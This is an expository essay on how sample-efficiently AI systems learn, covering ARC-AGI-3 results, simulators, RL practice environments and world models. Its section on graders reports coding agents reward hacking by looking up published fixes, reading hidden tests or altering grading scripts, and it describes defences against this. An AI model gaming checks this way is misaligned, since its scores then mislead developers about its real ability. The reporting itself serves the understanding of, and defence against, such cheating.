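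In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The test stops a model after it has taken five times as many actions as humans took, so any completed level earns about 4% or more. A total below 1% therefore means the models completed very few levels. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described models that beat a level without learning the game, so they could not build on that success in the next level.

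By September, the results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on unpublished games. According to R&D World, in one run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

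These scores depend heavily on memory. Astra scored 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports notes-only scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. A human player remembers previous levels unaided, so the full-memory version seems the fairer comparison. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to all users but rejects software made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

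Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got older models to do something similar by having them write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the 25 public games with this harness and 13% without it, with no change to its weights. The team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, so the score leaves out the actions in the discarded runs. Both cases resemble EMPA, except that the language model supplied the concepts that Tsividis and colleagues had built in by hand.

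The action count in *ARC-AGI-3* excludes reasoning steps, and Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also points out that equal action counts don't show that a model learned the same ideas as a person. A developer could also have trained a model on thousands of similar games. Holding back the test games prevents the model from memorising them, but doesn't show how much it has practised on others.

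### Whether learning in context counts

The models learn these games in context. This should count as sample efficiency, because it would be inconsistent to count a model's pretraining but not a teenager's childhood. People need at least tens of thousands of times fewer words than models when all learning is counted from the start. But the best models now need fewer actions than a typical person, counting from their first contact with an unfamiliar game.

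In-context learning also extends beyond short puzzles. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes a test in which models play a complex board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and they improved almost as much as people did.

People also keep what they learn, whereas a model loses what it learned in context when the context ends, unless some system stores a record of it or further training puts it into the weights. In the Experience Distillation experiment, such training kept about 65% of the improvement on practised software tasks, but little of it carried over to other tasks. Patel's example of the hundred professors concerns lasting skills, for which the evidence of a large human advantage is much stronger than for new games.

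### Training on limited text

Limiting a model's training data is the most direct way to compare people and models on language. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, does this with training sets of up to 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by age 13. Many entrants tried to imitate schooling by ordering the text from easy to hard, but this brought little improvement. A carefully ordered curriculum therefore probably doesn't explain why children learn language from so little data.

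Other researchers try to get more from a fixed body of text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trains a model to predict patterns on a grid before training it on text. Each pattern is produced by a different hidden rule, which the model has to infer from the earlier part of the pattern. Starting with about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, perhaps because predicting them trains the model to infer rules instead of memorising facts.

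*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the new documents the model produces to the training data. In models with 3 and 6 billion weights, this achieved up to about 60% of the gain in question answering that came from training on 20 times as much original text. The method saves data partly by using more computation per example, both to find the pairs and to generate the new documents.

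Patel doubts that the sample efficiency of training has improved much in recent years. Growth in model size alone should have improved it only a little. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 5 trillion weights would need about 144 billion tokens to reach the same loss, or about half as many.

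Better methods add to this, but the two pretraining experiments suggest gains of a few times rather than thousands of times. In-context learning has improved much faster, with scores on ARC-AGI-3 rising from 0.5% to 99.9% within six months. Patel and Han's experiment, which runs each year's training recipe on the same data, should measure progress in training more directly.

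## Simulators built by people

A hand-built simulator is a program in which people have written the rules of a task, such as the physics of a walking robot or the functions of a spreadsheet. RL in a simulator still needs a great many samples, often more than training on the real task would, but each sample takes far less time and money to collect.

### The price of a simulated hour

Two teams taught four-legged robots to walk, one in simulation and the other on the robot itself. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of robots at once on a single GPU. Training took less than 4 minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for slopes, stairs and obstacles, and the policy then worked on a real robot. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, used no simulator for their main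 result. Their robot learned to walk in 20 minutes, or about 20,000 environment steps. (A step here is one command to the leg motors, not a footfall.)

Rudin and colleagues updated their policy 1,500 times. In one of the settings they tested, each update used 98,304 environment steps, for a total of about 147 million. Each step covers a fiftieth of a second, so the run contained about 820 hours of simulated walking. Smith and colleagues list 14.7 million steps and 80 hours for this run, and both figures seem to be about ten times too low.

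This cost comparison prices a GPU at $2.50 an hour, the rate that Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses for an H100, a data-centre chip. It assumes that the person watching a real robot costs $30 an hour.

| | Simulated robots | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 147 million | 20,000 |
| Robot experience | 820 hours | 20 minutes |
| Elapsed time | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
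| Cost of the run | $0.83 | $10 |
| Cost per hour of experience | $0.001 | $30 |

At these rates, a real hour costs about 30,000 times as much as a simulated one, so simulation is cheaper if it needs fewer than 30,000 times as many hours. Here it needed about 2,500 times as many. Training a real robot for 820 hours would take 34 days without a break and cost about $25,000. These figures exclude the cost of the robots, their repairs and writing the simulator, which many training runs can share.

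The simulated robot learned to climb stairs and follow commands about speed and direction, while the real one learned to walk forward on one kind of ground at a time. Smith and colleagues also cite a team that trained a controller for the same model of robot entirely in simulation. Training took 1.2 billion steps, 60,000 times as many as the 20-minute run, and gathered about 4.5 months of experience in a day. The resulting controller could handle many kinds of terrain.

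Smith and colleagues needed few samples partly because they used more computation on each one. Their method reuses old experience, and methods of this kind update the network that predicts future reward up to 20 times as often as usual. They also restricted how far each joint could move, which proved crucial. This restriction drew on human knowledge about walking and kept the robot from trying many useless movements.

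Simulating more robots at once shortens training only up to a point, because policy updates have to happen one after another. If the total number of steps per update stays the same, each robot contributes fewer steps as more robots are added. Rudin and colleagues found that training worked poorly when each robot contributed fewer than 25 steps, or half a second of movement.

### Going back to an earlier state

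A simulator can also restart a task from the middle, which is rarely possible in the real world. Theorists study two forms of this. A generative model lets the learner pick any state and action and see what follows. Local resets let the learner return only to states it has already visited, as a player does by loading a saved game.

A generative model does not improve the earlier worst-case formula for small environments, but it can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when the learner has to generalise from features. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* constructs an environment in which every action has at least a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, so the learner gets through 20 steps in at most about one in a million episodes. Before the last step, it learns nothing about the best policy unless it happens to pick one particular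 action out of exponentially many.

With a generative model, the learner can go straight to the last step. The reward there is a weighted sum of d features, so d sufficiently varied queries are enough to determine all the weights, as in linear regression. Du and colleagues had already proved, more generally, that a generative model reduces the number of samples from exponential to polynomial if the best action's value is exactly linear in the features and always exceeds the other actions' values by a fixed margin.

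Local resets are enough for a similar guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for the same class of problems. The number of samples it needs, counting every step taken after a reset, is polynomial in the number of features, the episode length and the inverse of the margin.

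The environment with dead ends shows why resets help. Nearly every action has at least a one-in-six chance of avoiding a dead end. A learner that returns to its last safe state after each failure therefore needs at most six tries per step on average, or about 120 tries for 20 steps. Once it reaches the last step, it can keep returning there to try different actions.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) extends this beyond linear features. One problem it solves is learning in an environment where the few states the agent can influence are hidden among distractions it can't, like a robot's camera view of a busy street. Resets let the learner repeat the same action in the same state and average out the randomness in what follows. The method needs few samples but an impractical amount of computation, so the paper also gives a faster one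 that requires stronger assumptions. In practice, the program Go-Explore used resets to beat the best ordinary RL agents by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration.

Resets are easy for a language model reasoning in text, because the state is just the text so far. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model looks for the first mistake in a failed attempt and writes several new continuations from just before it. Training then applies only to the text after the reset, so it doesn't penalise the correct opening. On a coding benchmark, the model learned two to three times as fast as with either GRPO or resets to random steps, so most of the benefit came from choosing where to restart.

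Samanta and colleagues also prove that if the model can improve in a share p of the states it reaches, restarting only from those states reduces the number of samples guaranteed to be enough by a factor of 1/p², or 100 for p = 10%. The measured gain is much smaller than with this ideal choice of states, probably in part because the model often misjudges where it went wrong.

Agents can use resets too if the software saves the state of their environment. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests this on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds. When an attempt succeeds, the method saves its intermediate states and starts some later attempts from them. In the lock with 20 choices, an attempt that starts three choices from the end would succeed by chance one time in eight. But the method has no states to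 save until an attempt succeeds, so it would not help a learner find the combination the first time.

### From simulation to a real hand

OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports about 13,000 years of simulated experience, gathered over several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. An existing algorithm chose which faces to turn, and RL taught the hand to turn them without dropping the cube. The total includes months in which the team kept changing the simulator and the network, so a single run of the final method might have needed less experience.

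The best policy completed a scramble of the hardest kind, with 26 quarter turns, in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the hand had to rely on cameras for the face angles too, it never completed the full scramble in ten trials.

OpenAI solved the Rubik's Cube with a simulated hand in July 2017, but a year later its real hand could manipulate only a plain block. The loss of performance in moving from simulation to a real robot is called the sim-to-real gap. OpenAI attributes it partly to properties such as friction and damping, which are hard to measure and which change as a robot wears out.

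The team measured the gap on the simpler task of turning a block to up to 50 target positions in a row. One policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand.

Domain randomisation reduces the gap by varying the simulator's properties from one episode to the next, so that the real world is, in effect, one more variation. OpenAI varied the cube's size and mass, the friction, the lighting and gravity, which ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the true value is about 9.8).

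The effect of randomisation is clearest in the vision network that estimated the cube's orientation. Without randomisation, its average error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Random guesses would be off by about 126°, so the network had learned nothing usable about real images. With randomisation, the error rose slightly to 6.5° on simulated images but fell to 7.8° on real ones.

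The policy that averaged only 2.7 successes on the real hand had also trained with randomisation, but the researchers had chosen the ranges themselves. They then wrote a procedure that starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. With the same training time and computation, this raised the average on the real hand to 13.3, and longer training at a larger scale raised it to 32.0. Each average comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large.

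The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the particular hand and cube, similar to in-context learning in a language model. In simulated trials, it took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds once it had adapted.

Randomisation increases the number of samples needed, because the policy has to learn to control many different hands instead of one. OpenAI found that training from scratch took longer when the fixed randomisation ranges were wider. A more accurate simulator would reduce the number of extra samples, but people would have to measure the real hand more precisely. OpenAI in effect avoided that work by using more simulated experience, which is easy to generate.

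Walking required less variation. Rudin and colleagues randomised the ground's friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robots every ten seconds. They also used a neural network to imitate the robot's motors, which are hard to describe with equations. Simulators reproduce walking better than finger movements, probably because a foot touches the ground in a fairly simple way, while several fingers can slide over a cube and catch on its edges.

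### Practice environments for language models

Language-model agents practise in software simulators. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments for an Epoch AI newsletter. In a typical coding task, the environment contains a real code repository as it was before someone fixed a bug, and tools to edit and run the code. The agent receives a written instruction, and a grader runs tests on its solution.

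For office work, builders copy applications such as a holiday-rental website, a financial data terminal or Excel. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates or making a table of revenue by region. Simulating professional work also requires realistic documents. A company that builds environments describes one for legal work in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital. Lawyers write a scenario based on a real project and outline every message and file in the case, and language models help write the contents.

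| Item | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of an application like Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation for 64 attempts at one task | $480 |
| Computation for five training runs that use the task | $2,400 |

The first three figures come from Barber and Denain. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the computation costs in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assuming 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. xAI charged customers that price for its Grok 4 model, so the computation itself probably cost less. They published the estimates on the website of Mechanize, which sells such tasks, to argue that AI developers should spend more on each task.

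Five runs of 64 attempts make 320 episodes, so a task that costs $2,000 to build adds $6.25 to the cost of each episode, compared with $7.50 for the computation. Paying people to build tasks is affordable here because RL uses each task so many times. If a learner needed only five episodes per task, the human work would cost $400 per episode.

Mechanize says that one of its engineers takes about a week to turn an idea into a finished task, and that it bundles tasks into environments. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the figure as a week per environment, which understates the work whenever an environment contains several tasks. If a task takes 40 hours to make and is used for 320 episodes, each episode uses 7.5 minutes of an engineer's time.

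Mechanize's engineers look for something current models do badly and build a task around it, using coding agents to write most of the code. They spend the most time checking the grader. They also read records of many attempts to make sure models fail because they lack an ability, not because the task is unfair.

A task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. These limits fit the earlier result that the model learns nothing from groups with identical rewards. They also mean that a task becomes less useful as models improve, so builders have to keep making harder ones.

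Models can do much of the work of building a simulator. To build coding tasks for *IQuest-Q1*, an agent checks that each task's instructions, environment and grader agree, and fixes any mismatch. The grader must accept a known correct solution and reject an attempt that changes nothing. This catches graders that accept everything or reject everything, but a model could still find a wrong solution that passes.

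### Checkers that reward the wrong thing

Some graders reject good work. Mechanize describes a test that required a particular parameter name, which the model had no way to find out. In another case, the instructions said to upload the finished work to the main branch of a repository. The model made its own copy of the repository and uploaded the work to that copy's main branch, so the grader found nothing and gave it zero.

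Random errors of this kind shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers without reversing it. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.8. RL still favours right answers, although it may need more samples to average out the noise.

A flaw is more serious if a model can exploit it every time. If a shortcut always earns the full reward, the reward doesn't distinguish it from a real solution. RL will tend to reinforce whichever the model finds first, and the shortcut is usually easier to find. The number-guessing network described earlier had this problem on a small scale, since it apparently learned to collect partial credit instead of finding the number.

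Barber and Denain's interviewees report that coding agents also take shortcuts, such as searching for a published solution or looking through later versions of the repository, which contain the fix. A model rewarded for this would learn to look up answers, but its rising score would look like progress in programming. Interviewees named resistance to such cheating, known as reward hacking, as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

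*IQuest-Q1* describes three protections against cheating. The developers remove later versions and other leaked solutions before training, block commands that would retrieve them during an attempt, and afterwards check the records for agents that read hidden tests or altered the grading scripts. They exclude confirmed cases from training. They base the blocking rules on cheating they have already seen, so a new trick may work until someone notices it.

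A grader can also accept honest work that isn't good enough. Reed reports that the maintainers of the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports. If half of the accepted solutions are unusable, a model with an 80% pass rate produces usable solutions only 40% of the time. The number of samples it needed to reach 80% on the tests would then be a poor guide to how many it needs to become a good programmer.

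### Which tasks have good simulators

A simulator is most useful when it closely matches the real task, takes little compute to run and produces results that are easy to grade. Few simulators of tasks outside games and mathematics meet all three conditions.

| Task | What the model practises on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The exact rules | None for play under the same rules |
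| Mathematics problems with known answers | The problem itself | A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning |
| Fixing software bugs | The real code | Tests miss poor design |
| Office work | Copies of applications | Bugs, and no real colleagues or customers |
| Walking | Approximate physics | Motors and unusual ground |
| Handling objects | Approximate physics | Friction and contact between surfaces |
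| Some scientific computing | The real experiment | Each attempt is expensive |
| Negotiating or selling | At best, imitations of other people | Nobody knows how the real people would react |

Programming is unusually well suited to simulation because the practice environment can run the same code as the real job. The two differ mostly in how the work is graded. Copies of office software are less reliable, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many are too buggy to be useful.

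Even a perfectly faithful environment can be too expensive for RL. Hugging Face describes The Well, a benchmark for networks that predict physical processes such as fluid flow. A researcher tests a new network design by training it for 12 hours with each of five settings on each of 16 datasets, which takes 960 GPU-hours and costs about $2,400. If an RL system proposed designs and was rewarded based on their test results, one group of 64 attempts would cost about $154,000, or 320 times as much as the group in the coding estimate.

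Reed argues that for most other work, the available text describes the job but does not record anyone doing it. The many books about running a company, for example, contain few of the decisions and consequences that an agent would need to practise on. A builder can create a mock company with invented employees and customers, but the agent would learn how those invented people respond. Reed doubts that any simulator could supply the reactions of a real market.

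## Simulators learned from data

A world model is a simulator that a network learns from recorded experience, so nobody has to write the rules of the task. Model-based RL trains such a model and uses it to improve a policy. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, set out the usual loop:

1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores what it observes, does and earns.
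2. Supervised learning trains the world model to predict what follows each action, including the reward.
3. The policy practises inside the model, using RL on imagined episodes.
4. The agent goes back to the real environment with the improved policy, and the new records correct the model.

Some agents also use the learned model to plan, simulating possible moves before each real one. AlphaGo Zero planned in a similar way, but it used the exact rules of Go instead of a learned model.

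The second step gets far more than one bit from an episode because the model predicts every observation. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and ends in a win or a loss. A policy-gradient update receives at most one bit from that result. If each new observation contains ten bits the model could not predict, the same game provides 10,000 bits about how the environment works, regardless of who wins. In the lock with the light, a model that predicts the light learns from failed episodes which choices keep it on. But it can't learn that keeping the light on leads to the reward until some episode earns the reward.

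Two results suggest that these extra targets matter. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, trained that model mainly on rewards and its own estimates of future reward. With two hours of play per Atari game, it averaged 0.56 times the human score. EfficientZero builds on MuZero and also trains the model's predicted next state to match the real one. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.95 for it, though not all of the gain comes from this change, because EfficientZero made others too. For the second result, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent called DreamerV3 by stopping either the rewards or the images from shaping what its world model represents, and found that performance depended mostly on the images.

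### Two hours of Atari

DQN, DeepMind's first well-known Atari agent, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. The 100,000-step test allows 400,000 frames, a 500th as many. Scores on this test are usually relative to a person's:

```
normalised score = (agent − random play) / (person − random play)
```

According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the person had the same limit on samples to get used to each game, so a score of 1 means an agent learns about as much from two hours of play as a person does. The DQN figures below come from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, and the others come from Wang and colleagues.

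| Agent | Use of a world model | Frames per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 200 million | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| DreamerV3 | Practice | 400,000 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | None | 400,000 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero | Planning | 400,000 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Planning | 400,000 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

A few games dominate the means. EfficientZero V2 scored almost 14 times the human level on Breakout and 12 times on Demon Attack, and these two games account for more than a third of its total over 26 games. It beat the human score on 15 games and fell short on 11. (The individual scores in the paper average about 2.7, a little above the mean it reports.)

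EfficientZero V2 scored far below the person on some games: 0 against 29.6 on Freeway, 1,974 against 42,055 on Seaquest, and 99.8 against 69,571 on Private Eye. In Freeway, the player earns nothing until a chicken crosses a busy road, and Private Eye requires a search through many scenes. A world model can predict little about a reward the agent has never received or a room it has never entered, so the agent still needs a first success. BBF scored 25.5 on Freeway without a world model, so the game can be learned within two hours.

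Newer papers often report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an interquartile mean of 1.09, compared with 0.99 for the agent it builds on and 0.49 for DreamerV3. Its world model can copy parts of the previous frame instead of regenerating everything, which stops objects from vanishing or duplicating.

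Agents without a simulator have done nearly as well as agents with one. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged the estimates of five BBF networks and scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single network. BBF reuses stored experience heavily and is trained partly to predict a compressed description of future states, but it never practises on those predictions. Much of the progress since DQN therefore probably comes from learning from observations and reusing old experience, which a world model makes easy but an agent can also do without one.

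### Minecraft with and without the game

DreamerV3 practises in its world model and does not plan. The model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward, and whether the episode continues. To practise, DreamerV3 starts from a stored real situation and imagines up to 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come after those steps, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward. Practice takes little computation because DreamerV3 does not have to draw the imagined images.

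In Minecraft, all the DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, starting from random weights. At the game's 20 steps per second, that is about 58 days of play. People who already know the game need about 20 minutes. Training took nine days on one GPU, while OpenAI used 720 GPUs for about nine days to train VPT's imitation model, before any RL. However, DreamerV3 played with an easier rule for breaking blocks, so it did not have to hold down a key for a long time. On a set of 30 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million frames than two earlier model-free agents did after a billion steps, although the designers of those agents had not tried to save data.

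Its successor, Dreamer 4, was trained without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used the 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had paid people to record for VPT. They first trained a world model with two billion weights on the recordings, then trained it to predict the players' actions and rewards, which produced an imitator. Finally, they improved the imitator with RL inside the world model.

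Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning from recordings alone, succeeding in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%. VPT's imitator, which was trained on about 100 times as much video, rarely got past making sticks. Practice in the learned simulator made Dreamer 4's policy faster and helped most on the hardest items.

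Dreamer 4 used human data to train its simulator, reward predictor and first policy, and it started every imagined episode from a recorded situation. During RL, it also kept a penalty for departing from the imitator, like the one that AlphaStar and VPT needed. Dreamer 4 needed about 106 days of recorded human play but no practice of its own in the game, while DreamerV3 needed up to 58 days of practice and no recordings.

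Most of the recordings do not need to include the players' key presses. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but included the actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of image accuracy, this gave 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from using all the actions. When the actions came only from the ordinary Minecraft landscape, the model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two other regions, where its training data was video alone. This matters because there is far more video than there are records of the actions that produced it.

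### Errors that build up

In an imagined episode, the model bases each prediction on its earlier ones, so one mistake can make all later predictions wrong. If the model has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance that a k-step rollout contains no error is 0.99^k.

| Steps in each rollout | Rollouts free of error | Imagined steps before any error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
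| 16 | 85% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10% |

Ten thousand simulated steps can be split into 100 rollouts of 100 steps or 1,000 rollouts of 10. Both take about the same computation, but 95% of the steps in the shorter rollouts come before the simulator's first error in that rollout, compared with 63% in the longer ones.

RL makes the problem worse because it optimizes for reward even when the reward comes from the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly lets a ball pass through the opponent's paddle, a policy can learn to aim there, score well in simulated games and then lose real ones. A flawed grader causes the same difficulty, except that here the flaw is learned from data rather than written by a person. Janner and colleagues reduce the problem by training several models on the same data and picking one at random for each simulated step. A policy can then exploit a mistake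 reliably only if most of the models share it.

They also prove how much worse a policy can do in reality than in the model. If the policy stays close to the one that collected the data, the possible shortfall is

```
shortfall ≤ 2γ × r × ε / (1 − γ)²
```

where r is the largest reward per step and ε is the model's error per step. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall could be 198. The largest possible total is only 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing even at a 1% error rate.

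As a remedy, Janner and colleagues propose starting short rollouts from real states. The learner takes a situation from its stored experience, simulates a few steps with the model, then starts again from another. Like the local resets described earlier, this lets it practice late stages of a task without playing through the beginning. Murphy recommends starting from many points along each real episode, so that practice covers more than the opening. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends the approach by adapting the rollouts to where the model's uncertainty is low.

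Taken literally, the first version of the theorem for short rollouts implies that the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy changes, and found that the error grows more slowly when the model is trained on more data. With the measured growth in place of the worst case, the theorem implies that short rollouts are better than none if the model is accurate enough.

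A model can be useful even if it is often wrong. On Craftax-classic, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, the model of Kim and colleagues predicted every part of the next state correctly only 51% of the time. At that rate, 3.5% of five-step rollouts would be perfect. Some of these errors are unavoidable because creatures in the game move at random, so even a reasonable guess about where one will go can count as wrong. The agent still earned 72.5% of the available reward after a million real steps, compared with 65% for human experts, although people remained better at unlocking a wide variety of achievements.

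### Strong agents with weak simulators

If a world model can replace the environment, a new policy should be able to learn from scratch inside it. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with five agents in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained each agent as usual, froze its world model, and then used the agent's own RL method to train a new policy entirely inside that model.

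| World model | Agent trained in the usual loop | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The gap also appeared in games other than Pong. Lu and colleagues extended four of the projects to all 26 games, and the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the project. Each agent came from a single training run, but the drops are large and appear in nearly every game.

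The frozen models lost track of the ball, reversed its direction for no reason or failed to account for the paddle. They seemed to work under the policies they had trained with but broke down when a different player controlled the game. This is a coverage problem, because each model had learned mostly from situations that its own improving policy reached. In the usual training loop, new real experience keeps correcting the model near the situations the current policy reaches. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training and letting the policies continue to train. Two of the five agents clearly got worse, one got slightly worse, one did not get worse, and one showed no consistent pattern, so constant correction explains only part of the gap.

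The ball's size may be another cause. Every point depends on the ball, but it covers only a few pixels, so errors in it add little to the loss of a model trained to reproduce whole images. Images supply many more bits than rewards do, but Lu and colleagues had to specify which bits mattered by adding a loss for errors around the ball. With the same recordings and RL method, policies trained in the new models scored 6 to 12 points higher for four of the five designs, though the best still averaged −1.

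*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) presents the opposite ideal, in which real interaction is used only to train the model and all trial and error happens inside it. Dreamer 4 shows that this can work to some extent. Its model learned from more than 1,000 times as much experience as an agent gets in the two-hour Atari test, and that experience came from people who played in varied ways. Dreamer 4 also started practice from a competent imitator, whereas the new Pong policies started with no skill.

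### Driving, robots and text

Waymo (2026) announced a world model for its driverless cars. The model is built on Genie 3, a general video simulator from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. A simulation can begin with a real recorded event and continue with generated images, for example to show how the car would avoid a vehicle driving the wrong way. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that older simulators are limited by the data that companies collect on the road, while this one can produce situations Waymo's cars have never encountered. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) gives snow on the Golden Gate Bridge as an example.

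According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo attributes the simulator's ability to simulate snow to Genie 3's pretraining on a very large and varied set of videos. As in Minecraft, the samples come from pretraining instead of practice. Generated driving would save the most real miles in rare cases, but these are also the hardest to check because there is so little real driving to compare them with. The video of a tornado can look realistic, for example, even if the simulated wind pushes the car in the wrong direction.

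Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on recordings of a real robot handling objects. People could then steer the simulated robot to pick things up, turn over a bowl or move a towel, and the model responded plausibly in real time. The more important test is whether a policy trained inside the simulator succeeds on the real robot, and the Pong results are a reason not to assume that it would.

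Control tasks that use physics simulators instead of real robots allow a direct comparison with model-free training. On each task, Wang and colleagues gave every agent the same number of steps, between 50,000 and 200,000. Each score is an average over 20 tasks, with a maximum of about 1,000.

| Agent | Uses a world model | From images | From joint positions and speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 726 | 723 |
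| DreamerV3 | Yes | 499 | 517 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | – | 741 |
| Best model-free agent tested | No | 437 | 552 |

The best model-based agents had a clear advantage, but a world model did not guarantee one. When the input was joint positions and speeds, DreamerV3 did slightly worse than the model-free agent.

In text tasks, a language model can serve as the simulator. Gou and colleagues explain that it can predict an environment's replies either after special training or from examples in its prompt. An agent could then rehearse a conversation or a sequence of commands without carrying it out. Errors build up here too, and predictions become unreliable in situations unlike those in the records. Gou and colleagues therefore shortened the rollout to a single decision for Experience Distillation, which needs no world model because there is nothing to simulate after that decision.

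Language models are a poor substitute for an environment that is already exact and inexpensive to run. Running a program usually takes less compute than having a large network predict its output, and the result is always right. A learned simulator is more useful when each real attempt is slow or expensive, such as a laboratory measurement or a lawyer's review, but these tasks also have fewer records to train it on.

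### Paying with computation

World models reduce the number of real samples needed by using more computation on each one. In DreamerV3, both larger networks and more training updates per real step reduced the experience needed. Even without a simulator, extra computation can make better use of the same samples. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised their score from 0.84 to 0.96 with five networks, using about eight times as much GPU time. The benefit depends on how the computation is used, however. When they instead made one BBF network about as large as the five combined, training took 14 times as long as for the original and the score fell to 0.72.

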